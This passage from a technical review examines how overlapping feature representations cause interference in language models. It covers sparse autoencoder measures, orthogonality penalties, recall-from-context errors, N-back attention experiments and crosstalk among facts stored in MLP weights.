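The network combined this helpful crosstalk with a negative bias and a ReLU, which prevented false readings of "Christmas" in other texts about December. As a result, the reading for "Christmas" was low in unusual contexts. Vompa illustrates the same weakness with "Christmas in July", where the error is a false "December" rather than a missed "Christmas".

In a network with 800 dimensions and a required R² of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The network presumably reconstructed most of the remaining 5,405 words too poorly to qualify for either group.

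Words can therefore be arranged sensibly even when their values are inaccurate. Words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered by meaning, because the network had placed them among related words without storing much that was specific to each one.

Overlap can also have causes other than co-occurrence. In another experiment, a small network learned to give the direction from one American city to another. The training pairs did not specially associate neighbouring cities, but the network still arranged the cities as a map. When the researchers kept only the directions for the two map coordinates, accuracy fell just from 97.9% to 93.2%. Two nearby cities can thus have similar vectors because the task requires their locations.

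These networks only reconstruct or classify simple inputs, so they show how correlations can produce useful overlap but don't measure how much of a language model's overlap is useful. However, a two-layer transformer trained to identify which words had appeared so far developed the same clusters and circle of months.

### Effective interference in sparse autoencoders

To apply the idea to a language model, one needs a list of features and their values on each input. Researchers usually get both from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

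z = σ(Wᵀx + b)

x̂ = Dz

The columns of W are the probe vectors, x is the activation and b is a bias. The function σ sets most of the readings to zero. In a *TopK* autoencoder, for example, σ keeps only the k largest. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the columns of D, which are the representation vectors. Training adjusts W, b and D so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the *effective interference* between two features i and j as the inner product of their representation vectors, dᵢ and dⱼ, multiplied by the average product of their values. For vectors of length 1, it has three factors:

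effective interference = cosine × share of inputs on which both are active × average of zᵢzⱼ on those inputs

If the values are always 0 or 1, the last factor is 1, and the three pairs in the example have an effective interference of 0, 0.006 and 0.054, although their cosines are the same. A weak interaction on many inputs can also equal a strong one on few inputs. A pair active together on 10% of inputs with values of 1 has an effective interference of 0.06, and so does a pair active together on 0.1% of inputs with values of 10.

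This number measures how much the overlap changes the average squared length of the reconstruction, not how much harm the overlap does, despite its name. For the pair that usually occurs together, the two features contribute 0.1 each and the overlap adds 2 × 0.054, for a total of 0.308. This pair has the highest effective interference of the three pairs, but its error is smaller than the independent pair's with either kind of adjusted readout. The pair that never occurs together has an effective interference of zero, but one feature can still cause a false reading of the other. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive and negative ones destructive, but stress that the sign doesn't show whether the overlap helps or harms the reconstruction or the model's behaviour.

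Their main experiments use activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768 dimensions. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 16,384 features, on 200 million tokens. About 40 features are active on each token. If all pairs of features were equally likely, a given pair would be active together on one token in 172,000. In the TopK autoencoders, the average rate for a pair was close to this estimate, so most overlaps hardly ever have an effect.

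In the most restricted version, the encoder and decoder share the same unit vectors and there is no bias. During training, the average squared cosine between its features rose, while the average squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Someone who looked only at the cosines would wrongly conclude that interference was getting worse.

Costa and Tolooshams explain this with a calculation for one input on which exactly two features are active. If their cosine is ρ, a small training step of size η changes it to approximately

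ρ − 2ηρ‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖²

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. With a cosine of 0.6, values of 1 and a step size of 0.01, the cosine falls by about 0.01. This pressure exists only on inputs that activate both features, so training separates the features that occur together and can leave the others close. The proof covers only two active features and simple gradient steps, but the experiments, with about 40 active features and a different training algorithm, show a similar tendency.

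The other versions have more freedom, and features that are often active together can keep a positive cosine in them. They avoid the resulting errors in different ways:

- **A bias** cancels the average crosstalk that a feature receives when it is active.
- **A variable length for each probe vector** shrinks the reading. For the pair that usually occurs together, the formula that Costa and Tolooshams derive gives a factor of 1/(1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.65, close to the 0.63 calculated above.
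- **Separate encoder vectors** can be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of other features that are often active at the same time, even if those representation vectors overlap with one another.

The version with separate vectors had the most constructive interference. Positive and negative interactions together amounted to 40 to 50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, with a net contribution of 15 to 25%. This version also reconstructed the activations better than the restricted one, reducing the unexplained share of the variance in the TopK autoencoder from 11.8% to 8.3%. But it has more adjustable weights, so the comparison does not prove that constructive interference caused the improvement.

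On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, interference in autoencoders with 1,000 features and 10 active at a time was again lowest in the most restricted version and grew as the restrictions were relaxed. Other researchers' autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B also had substantial effective interference, usually more than those Costa and Tolooshams trained with separate vectors.

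The values for individual pairs are less reliable than these general patterns. When the restricted TopK autoencoder was retrained from different starting weights, only 8.9% of its features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9. A researcher who finds strong effective interference between two features should therefore check whether it reappears in a second autoencoder.

### Training features to be more orthogonal

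Overlap matters more when a researcher changes a feature directly. Steering can produce combinations of features that never occur in ordinary text, so the model was not trained to handle them. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf therefore tried to reduce the overlap through training in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026). They prove an upper bound on the average error that an intervention causes in a simplified model, and this bound decreases as the mean squared cosine between features decreases.

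The researchers took an existing TopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features and fine-tuned it on mathematical problems, adding a penalty on the squared inner products between representation vectors. Calculating the penalty for all pairs would have taken too much computation, so each training step calculated it for 1,024 randomly chosen features. They then placed the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26, so that all information had to pass through it with only 20 features active, and fine-tuned the rest of the model while keeping the autoencoder's representation vectors fixed.

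They compared three strengths of the penalty with no penalty. Stronger penalties consistently reduced the overlap but could not eliminate it. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, Shi and colleagues' bound implies a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.020, barely below the 0.021 for random vectors.

To test whether features could be changed separately, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that represent male first names. They took 30 word problems, inserted each of the 12 names, and swapped that name's feature for each of the other 11, which gave 3,960 tests. Ideally, the model would use the new name and leave everything else unchanged. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

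| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that use the new name | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| Share of the original wording preserved, in order | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| Difference between the features active before and after the change | 0.222 | 0.214 |

The first result is a clear improvement, but the other two are small. The two weaker penalties gave worse results than no penalty for both wording (0.746 and 0.730) and active features (0.254 and 0.235), so less overlap did not always mean fewer side effects. The strongest penalty also improved the active features measure in further tests on locations and animals.

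Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between penalties. Another language model matched descriptions of features with texts that activate them 37 to 47% of the time, where guessing would give 20%, and these differences were not significant either. Training each model took about 24 hours on four large processors, but the version without a penalty required the same two stages.

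It is unknown whether the fine-tuning harms other abilities, because it and the main tests used only mathematical problems. The tests also require little independence between features, since changing a person's name should not alter the calculation. A harder test would change a quantity or an operation and check whether the answer changed correctly. The penalty gives equal weight to all pairs of features, including those that never occur together. This makes sense for steering, where any combination is possible, but in the model's ordinary operation it may remove overlap that is harmless or useful.

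### Activating several features at once

*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* points out that when many features are active, a ReLU turns symmetrical crosstalk into a positive average, because it removes only the negative part. If the crosstalk on an inactive feature is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, the average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. For random directions, s is √(k/d).

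In 4,096 dimensions, this average is 0.03 with 20 active features and 0.12 with 400. A bias of −0.25 lowers it to practically zero with 20 active features, but only to 0.04 with 400. Later layers add up the outputs of thousands of neurons, so even a small average could matter if no later bias cancels it.

Overlap among the active features can also increase the crosstalk on all the others. If two features with a value of 1 have orthogonal vectors, the squared length of their sum is 2. If the vectors have a cosine of 0.6, it is 3.2, and the typical crosstalk on an unrelated feature is √1.6 = 1.26 times as large. The paper's formula exaggerates this effect by a factor of roughly 50 in 4,096 dimensions, because it makes the extra variance proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, while a direct calculation for random directions gives 1/d.

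The paper also predicts a sudden collapse, in which false activations become unavoidable once the number of active features exceeds a certain fraction of the number of dimensions. The ReLU effect is sound, but the evidence for a sharp collapse in language models is weak. In an experiment with features for the colours and shapes of simple objects, taken from the vision-language model Qwen-VL, false activation rose abruptly, and earlier than the theory for random directions predicts. The paper attributes this to correlations between the features. However, it compared the result with the theory's own curve, not a separate simulation of random features, so an error in the formula could also explain the gap. The manuscript also gives inconsistent values for the effective dimension of k active features, which helps determine the threshold. It is about k in the main text and k/2 in an appendix.

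Other results suggest that having more features active does not always increase interference. When Costa and Tolooshams allowed their TopK autoencoders more active features per token, pairs of features were active together more often but with smaller values, and net interference showed no consistent trend. Crosstalk can also cancel. In the Wikipedia experiment, "December" alone raised the reading for "Christmas", but when a text mentioned all 12 months, their contributions almost cancelled out.

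## Testing whether interference causes errors in recall from context

Sparse autoencoders can show how much features overlap, but linking overlap to wrong answers requires a task in which a model must recall one stored item among many similar ones. In one task, a value changes repeatedly and the model must report the latest value. In another, the model compares each letter of a string with the letter a few places earlier.

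### Recalling the latest value

Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when earlier information disrupts the recall of later information. For example, if a patient's log records a blood pressure of 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, the first two readings could interfere with recall of the current value, 125. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) measured this interference in language models using 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each category received between 3 and 400 values in a randomly mixed stream, with no category updated twice in a row. The model then had to give the last value of every category.

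Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling of the updates lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category. These values came from just before the last update when there were few updates, and from further back as the number grew.

Telling a model to forget a category's earlier values hardly helped. It raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. Models that reason in writing did no better than their ordinary versions in three of four comparisons. It worked better to add a fake exchange to the prompt in which the user asks for all the values, the assistant answers, and the user starts a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate after 150 updates as it normally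 was after 30 to 45.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* repeated the test with 39 models and also asked for the *first* value of each category. Average accuracy on the last value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value fell less, to 25% with 300, and every model did better on first values than on last values. Performance varied widely between models. On a score that combines accuracy across all numbers of values per category, with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus reached 170 for last values, GPT-5 reached 99 and o1 reached 22.

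### Why these errors don't reveal their cause

Two different failures can make a model return the same outdated value. The model may attend to the wrong tokens, or it may attend to the right tokens while information about older values still affects its answer by other routes.

The shape of the decline doesn't distinguish them either. The softmax makes attention weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If the target's score exceeds those of K competitors by Δ, its weight is

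1 / (1 + Ke^(−Δ))

If the target's attention score before the softmax is 4 higher than each competitor's, the target receives 85% of the attention among 10 competitors, 65% among 30, 35% among 100 and 15% among 300. Its share falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of competitors, even though no content has leaked from one item into another. Crosstalk also grows with the number of competitors and can produce a similar curve.

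Wang and Sun ruled out input length as an alternative explanation by giving all 46 categories the same number of updates and changing only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when reporting two categories and less than 5% accurate when reporting all 46. The number of stored distractors can't explain this difference either, because it was the same in both cases.

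Wang and Sun also lengthened the values by joining several words. Every model's accuracy fell below 40% with ten-word values, and accuracy fell below 5% with forty-word values. They interpret the similar declines as signs of a single limited capacity for resisting interference. But a model has to reproduce every word of a long value, and an independent error rate of 9% per word would be enough to reduce accuracy to 39% for ten words and 2% for forty.

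Some of the results fit poorly with crosstalk alone. When the updates came in a fixed sequence instead of a random order, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then collapsed. A simple sum of crosstalk terms would be the same in either order. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* also reports that with 200 or more values per category, single runs tended to score either above 85% or below 5%. If crosstalk disturbed each of the 46 answers in a run independently, runs with an average accuracy of 50% would mostly fall between 35% and 65%. So something shared by all the answers in a run must also affect accuracy, perhaps a general preference for early or late values.

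The advantage of first values has at least two possible explanations. One is interference in storage. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the tokens of a category's first value contain nothing from its later values, while those of the last value may contain traces of all the others. The other is selection, since early tokens also tend to attract more attention. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* attributes larger models' better recall of first values to superposition, because larger models have more room for separate directions, but describes its mechanisms as unconfirmed explanations proposed after the fact.

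### The N-back task and sensitivity

The N-back task is simple enough to trace inside a model. The current letter is the *query*, and the letter N places earlier is the *target*. In the string "r, t, r, k, r" with N = 2, the final "r" matches its target. In "r, k, t, r", the final "r" does not match because its target is "k". The "r" three places back is a lure.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this task. In a common version with 8 matches among 24 letters, a model that always answers "no match" is right 67% of the time. Researchers therefore use the sensitivity *d′* ("d prime") from signal detection theory:

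d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model reports as matches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model with 81% hits and 23% false alarms has a d′ of z(0.81) − z(0.23) = 0.88 + 0.74 = 1.62. A model that answers "match" equally often for matches and non-matches has a d′ of 0, whatever its bias toward either answer.

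*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) applied the task to GPT-3.5, whose performance fell sharply between N = 1 and N = 3, much as people's does. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) suspected that weak models had misunderstood the instructions, so they had models name the letter N places back before judging whether it matched the current one. When asked for the letter two places back, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat was right only 9% of the time, because it almost always named the letter one place back. Gemma 2 27B started correctly but drifted towards the one-back task about halfway through. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time at N = 2 and 57% of the time at N = 10.

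A test of interference must exclude models that are doing a different task. Gong showed each model three solved sequences and the correct answers to all earlier letters, so that the model's own mistakes could not accumulate. The rule that best fitted a model's answers differed from the intended one in only 14 of 90 combinations of model and N, all of which involved small models and N of at least 4. The median d′ of the 15 models still fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. Even the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, had its d′ fall from 4.28 to 1.15.

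*Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) considers N-back fundamentally limited as a test of working memory in language models. N-back is better suited to studying interference, because every letter remains in the input, so any error must arise when the model retrieves or uses a letter.

### Two explanations for the same errors

According to the *precision account*, attention can't concentrate on the target because adjacent letters have similar positions and receive similar scores, so the head sometimes reads a neighbouring letter. Gong and Zhang (2024) developed this explanation in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, using small transformers trained on the task. During training, attention became concentrated on the position N places back. In models with one layer and one head, attention was more spread out and accuracy was lower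 when N was larger. But most models with more heads or layers exceeded 95% accuracy, so the evidence for a limit came from the simplest models.

According to the *interference account*, attention finds the target, but the content of other letters corrupts the decision. Geometry could matter in both accounts, because an attention score is an inner product. Overlap between the vectors that mark positions could therefore also direct attention to the wrong position, as it can when two binding vectors are too close. The accounts differ in whether the error arises while the model is looking for the letter or using it.

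*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026; later retitled *In-context superposition*) found evidence for the second account. A two-layer transformer trained on working-memory tasks could solve them perfectly, but a range of pretrained language models could not. Their errors were biased towards recent items, and their representations of the items were entangled. Successful recall depended on suppressing irrelevant content to isolate the target. When Xiong and colleagues suppressed directions that encode letter identity, performance improved.

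These findings are also consistent with the precision account. Imprecise attention would favour recent neighbours of the target too, so a particular error need not come from entangled representations. Attention averaged over many trials peaks at the target, but the average doesn't show where the model attended on the trials it got wrong. Gong therefore examined those trials separately.

### Attention on misses and false alarms

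Gong first used activation patching to identify the heads that matter for the task, copying the output of one head at a time between runs on two sequences that differed only in the target letter. One head usually dominated. At N = 2, patching that head alone restored between 16% and 73% of the difference between the runs, depending on the model.

For the five most important heads, Gong counted the target as located if its line received at least as much attention as each of the lines immediately before and after it. On correctly answered matches, the heads located the target 88 to 91% of the time. On misses, the median rates were 84%, 93% and 92% for N = 2, 3 and 4. The heads located the target about as often when the model failed as when it succeeded, so failure to locate the target can't explain most misses.

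However, the criterion is lenient, since a target with 34% of the attention would count as located even if two neighbours had 33% each. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is also an exception to the pattern in the medians. Its top heads failed to locate the target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads failed to locate it on 45% of misses at N = 3. Other heads may locate the target in these models, because large models spread the task over more heads, but the measurements don't establish this.

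On false alarms to lures, by contrast, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target 91 to 96% of the time. Taken alone, this is what the precision account predicts, and lure errors are the most characteristic errors of the task. Gong attributes the attention pattern to the heads attending to lines with the query's letter. On correctly answered non-matches, where the target has a different letter, they locate the target only about 25% of the time. Such heads would find a lure, and the model would then have to use the lure's distance to reject it.

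The linear probe that distinguished true matches from lures almost perfectly at N = 2 supports this explanation. At N = 3, it scored a random match above a random lure a median 98% of the time, compared with 58% for the model's own preference. The probe performed at chance on the input, so the model's layers must have computed the distance information. That information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. It was weaker in the GPT-2 family, where the probe recognised only 53 to 69% of the false alarms at N = 3 as lures.

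The probe's success means that matches and lures are linearly separable in most of these models, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't force the errors. If crosstalk causes the errors, the later layers must either read along a direction that also picks up distractors or make too little use of the direction the probe found. A model can fail to use information that a probe can decode, as with traits in the prior-entity slot, so only an intervention can show what affects the answer.

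### Sharpening attention and removing distractor content

Gong sharpened attention by dividing a head's scores by 0.67 before the softmax. If the target had 60% of the attention and two neighbours had 20% each, this would change the weights to about 72%, 14% and 14%. If imprecise attention caused the errors, sharpening it should improve performance.

To test interference, Gong reduced the letter content of the distractors. The method uses the 19-dimensional letter-identity subspace, which he estimated from separate calibration sequences:

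1. For each query, select every earlier letter except the target.
2. Find the part of its activation, after subtracting the overall mean, that lies in the letter subspace.
3. Subtract half of that part from all tokens on the letter's line, at the input and after every layer.

This leaves the target unchanged but makes the distractor letters harder to identify. The table gives the median effects. The main comparisons cover 43 combinations of model and N, from N = 2 to N = 4, after Gong excluded two in which the unmodified model performed near chance.

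| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads (N = 2 and 3) | −0.32 |
| Replace the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads from the same layers | 0.00 |
| Halve the letter content of the distractors | +0.60 |
| Remove the letter content of the distractors completely | +0.46 |
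| Suppress a random subspace of the same size in the distractors | −0.03 |
| Remove the letter content of the target instead (N = 2 and 3) | −1.54 |

Halving the distractors' letter content improved performance in 42 of the 43 combinations. The median false-alarm rate at N = 2 and 3 fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate rose only from 81% to 83%. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.6 before halving and 2.3 after. The largest gain was in Qwen2.5-14B, whose d′ at N = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38, well above its 2.42 at N = 2 without halving.

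Flattening the attention of three heads hurt performance more than sharpening it helped, so it was already close to its best sharpness. Gong also changed the sharpness of every head at once, and found that slightly flatter attention was best in 19 of 30 cases and sharper attention in 2. This test is less specific because it also alters heads that don't help find the target.

Suppressing distractors helped larger models more, and removing the top ten heads hurt them less. Removing those heads reduced d′ by a median of about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. These results support Gong's view that as models grow, the particular heads become less important while interference remains.

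### A linear model of the decision

Gong uses a linear model to explain why suppression works better than sharpening. It assumes that the later layers use a fixed probe vector to read a single number from the activation at the query. This number is the sum of a signal for match or non-match, crosstalk from the distractors' letters, and noise.

Let S be the difference that the signal creates between the average readings for matches and non-matches. Let β be the average crosstalk on matches minus the average crosstalk on non-matches. Lures occur on non-matches and push the reading towards "match", so β is negative and narrows the gap. Crosstalk also varies from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of σ_D, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ_z. If noise and letters are independent, their variances add up, and

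d′ = (S + β) / √(σ_D² + σ_z²)

Removing a fraction α of every distractor's letter content multiplies all the crosstalk by 1 − α:

d′(α) = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

With S = 2, β = −0.4, σ_D = 0.6 and σ_z = 0.8, d′ is 1.6/1 = 1.6 without suppression. Halving the letter content widens the gap to 1.8 and lowers the total standard deviation to 0.85, so d′ rises to 2.1. Removing the letter content completely raises d′ to 2/0.8 = 2.5.

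A random subspace has little effect because it contains little letter content. In the narrowest stream in the study, it contains on average 19/512, or 3.7%, of the squared length, and it contains less in wider streams.

Sharpening a head's attention can remove at most the crosstalk that enters through the attention the head gives to distractors. If the head already gives the target 80% of its attention, all the distractors share the remaining 20%. Sharpening that head doesn't remove crosstalk from other heads or earlier layers, whereas suppression reduces the letter content at its source.

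The model plausibly explains the results, but Gong did not derive it from a trained network's weights. It assumes that information about the letters reaches the decision along fixed linear routes. In a real transformer, the letters also determine where attention goes, so changing them can change the routes.

### One attention layer and two

Interference doesn't explain every transformer's errors. The simplest model that Gong and Zhang studied has one attention layer and no residual stream, so its decision is a linear function of a weighted average of letter vectors. With fixed attention weights, such a function can't test whether two letters are equal.

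Let f be the contribution of the current letter and g that of the target, and suppose there are only two letters, A and B. The matching pairs AA and BB score f(A) + g(A) and f(B) + g(B). The non-matching pairs AB and BA score f(A) + g(B) and f(B) + g(A). Both sets have the same total, so the two matches can't both score higher than the two non-matches.

The comparison must therefore take place in the attention weights, which depend on both letters. Gong confirmed this in 720 trained one-layer models. When he fixed attention on exactly the current letter and the target, d′ fell almost to zero. Attending to the right letters did not help because the model had lost its only means of comparing them.

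This also complicates the precision account of the one-layer models. Their performance does fall as N grows, from a d′ of 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. But the margin by which the target's position score exceeded its neighbours' scores did not shrink steadily, and it predicted neither d′ nor false alarms on lures. The change in attention to the target between matches and non-matches was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.62 with d′. Sharpening attention made these models worse for every N up to 5.

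A second layer removes the restriction. A head in the first layer can use position alone to find the letter N places back and copy it to the current position. The residual stream there contains both letters, so the second layer can compare them directly, either in an attention score or in an MLP layer. With learned position codes, two-layer models reached a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N. A single model trained on all values of N, with a cue for the current one, reached 7.7 to 7.8. Models without position codes failed because the first layer could not pick out the letter at the correct distance.

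The pretrained models have between 6 and 48 layers, so their architecture permits this solution. They would also be wide enough if they had nothing else to store. Twenty-four separate 19-dimensional subspaces, one for each letter in a sequence, need 456 dimensions, and the narrowest stream has 512. The errors therefore depend on how ordinary training organises a general-purpose model, not on a limit that all deep transformers share.

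### Other explanations for the improvement

The suppression experiment is the best evidence that distractor content contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence about how it does so, partly because the intervention uses knowledge of the target. Suppose a model only checks how strongly the query's letter appears among the earlier letters. A match and a lure would normally both score 1. After the intervention, a match would still score 1 but a lure would score 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 would separate them. Performance would improve because the intervention had marked the target, even if unwanted crosstalk had not caused the errors.

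The intervention may also change where the model attends. Attention scores depend on the letters, so weakening a lure reduces the attention it receives from a head that matches on the query's letter. The improvement could therefore come from better selection as well as cleaner readout. To separate the two, one could suppress letter content only in the values (the information that heads retrieve) and leave the keys (which affect where heads attend) unchanged.

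Gong's replication of Xiong and colleagues' method partly avoids these problems. It removes one direction at the positions where the model answers, so it doesn't mark the target among the earlier letters. The median improvement was 0.11, about a fifth of the gain from suppressing the distractors. A modest benefit therefore remains without marking the target. The difference between the two gains doesn't show how much of the larger one came from marking, because the methods also remove different amounts of content.

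The control with a random subspace has a similar weakness. It shows that removing 19 arbitrary dimensions doesn't help, but doing so changes the activations much less than removing the letter subspace does. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of some other content from the distractors. The control that removes the target's letter content confirms that the model needs this subspace to do the task.

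In the linear model, complete removal should always beat half removal, but the measured gain was 0.46 for complete removal and 0.60 for half removal. Gong does not explain this, but notes that complete removal went too far in Qwen2.5-7B. Applying the method repeatedly may partly explain the result. If each halving carries over to the next layer, halving at the input and at three layers leaves one sixteenth of a letter's original content, unless the model writes it again. "Half" removal would then leave substantial letter content in the early layers and very little in the later ones. The early layers may need that content for computations that help with the task, but testing this would require suppressing it at separate layers.

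The experiment also leaves the angles unchanged, because suppression reduces each distractor's value. It therefore doesn't test whether a smaller inner product with the probe vector would prevent the errors. Gong did not measure principal angles between the subspaces of different letters. The evidence that angles predict errors comes from separate studies of combined concepts, where the relationship was weak for single questions.

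Gong's detailed tests all use strings of letters and models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. He warns that the findings about particular heads may not transfer to larger models. They may also not transfer to answers that a model works out in writing. In the experiments of Hu and Lewis, for example, the model names the retrieved letter first, which turns one hidden comparison into two visible steps. The update test also differs from N-back, because its answers are words chosen from hundreds of possibilities and a model has to find the end of a long series instead of counting back a fixed distance. Its errors could therefore have a different cause from those in N-back, and no one has yet checked by tracking attention and suppressing outdated values in the update test.

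## Interference between facts stored in weights and embeddings

A model may answer "the euro" when asked "What is the currency of Switzerland?", even though the question contains no distractors. It learned the right answer in training along with many other facts, and these can also interfere with one another. How they interfere depends on where the model stores them, which may be in the matrices of its MLP layers or in the vectors that represent the entities.

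### Crosstalk in a matrix of facts

The simplest model of storage in matrices is the linear associative memory of the 1970s. Each fact consists of a *key* k for the entity and a *value* v for the answer. (These are not the keys and values of attention heads.) The outer product vkᵀ is a matrix that turns any query q into v multiplied by the inner product k · q. Adding the outer products of all the facts gives a single matrix W. If the keys have length 1, querying W with the key of fact j returns

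Wkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ), where the sum runs over every fact i other than j

Querying a linear key-value memory returns the wanted value plus every other stored value, each weighted by the overlap of its key with the query. Every other stored fact therefore causes crosstalk unless its key is orthogonal to the query, whereas only active features cause crosstalk in a readout of an activation.

Suppose a matrix stores three facts, with (1, 0) for the franc and (0, 1) for the euro:

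| Country | Key | Value | Output for "franc" | Output for "euro" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | (1, 0, 0) | franc | 1 | 1.2 |
| Austria | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | euro | 0.6 | 1.36 |
| Germany | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | euro | 0.6 | 1.36 |

The matrix has the rows (1, 0, 0) for "franc" and (1.2, 0.8, 0.8) for "euro". Austria and Germany each overlap with Switzerland by only 0.6, but both are stored with "euro", so their contributions add up to 1.2. This exceeds the score of 1 for "franc", so the answer for Switzerland is wrong. An exception among similar entities is therefore especially vulnerable to interference.

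A better matrix, with rows (1, −0.75, −0.75) and (0, 1.25, 1.25), returns all three values exactly. Each row acts as a probe vector for one answer. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes a similar correction for inserting a fact into a trained matrix. The correction multiplies the new key by the inverse of the keys' covariance matrix. As with exact probes, the keys must be linearly independent, which limits the memory to one arbitrary fact per dimension.

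An MLP can also shrink the overlaps before adding up the values. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, construct an MLP that weights each value by approximately the square of the overlap between its key and the query. In the example, 0.6 becomes 0.36, so the euro's output for Switzerland falls to 0.72, below the franc's. The *margin*, the output for the right answer minus that for a competitor, rises from −0.2 to 0.28. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) argues more generally that a sharper selection function reduces interference between memories.

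### Why overlapping keys can still be useful

A memory can hold many more facts than it has dimensions if some crosstalk is acceptable. For random keys and values of length 1 in d dimensions, each stored fact adds crosstalk with a standard deviation of 1/d to the score of a wrong answer, because the crosstalk is the product of two random overlaps of size 1/√d. With F facts, the total crosstalk has a standard deviation of about √F/d.

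In 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 facts produce crosstalk with a standard deviation of 0.077. The highest-scoring wrong answer gets about 0.34, well below the right answer's score of 1. With a million facts, the highest wrong score is about 1.2, so most of the answers retrieved are wrong. Capacity therefore grows roughly with d², the number of entries in the matrix. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) likewise found that networks with random embeddings could store a number of facts proportional to their parameter count.

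For an MLP with m hidden neurons, Garcia and colleagues prove that the crosstalk term in the margin is at most on the order of √(F log F/(md)) when the embeddings point in random directions. Crowded keys or values increase it. They also find that a barely positive margin is not enough inside a transformer, because attention passes the MLP a noisy version of the key.

Overlapping keys also make facts harder to learn. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer with random embeddings that must find a marked token in a sequence and produce its label. Reducing the embedding dimension saves parameters but requires more training examples. When sequences are short, the network can store close to the maximum number of facts while training on nearly the fewest possible examples, but long sequences require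 either more parameters or more examples. The proof covers only three steps of gradient descent, although longer training showed a similar pattern.

### How far real MLP layers behave this way

In a transformer's MLP layer, the hidden neurons' activations serve as the key, which the second matrix turns into a value (*MuEdit*, 2026). Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025), in *How Linearly Associative are Memories in Large Language Models?*, measured the angles between such keys in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. Keys from randomly selected tokens were relatively close to orthogonal, which suggests little crosstalk. Keys from the subjects of factual statements were significantly further from orthogonal.

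*SUIT* (2025) offers a possible reason: a subject's key contains general features shared by many entities as well as features specific to that subject. But overlapping keys don't necessarily interfere, since the corrected matrix in the currency example works perfectly with them. Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP is equivalent to an associative memory that measures similarity after correcting for the covariance of its keys, if the covariance matrix is invertible. The corrected similarity is therefore a better guide to crosstalk than the raw angle between keys. The proof rewrites the same calculation in another form, so it is not evidence that a trained MLP stores one fact per key.

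Fine-tuning provides a more direct test. Adding a new fact with value v to a matrix changes the matrix's response to an old key by v times the overlap between the two keys, so new facts should mainly damage old facts about similar entities. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on thousands of new facts. Its accuracy on facts it had learned earlier, which were not in the fine-tuning set, peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points.

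To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues gave invented entities either plausible names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The damage grew sharply with the number of new facts when the names were plausible, but stayed near zero even after a million facts when they were random. A general shortage of capacity should have caused damage in both cases. The two kinds of name also differ in other ways, such as how the model divides them into tokens, but the result strongly suggests that similarity matters more than the number of facts.

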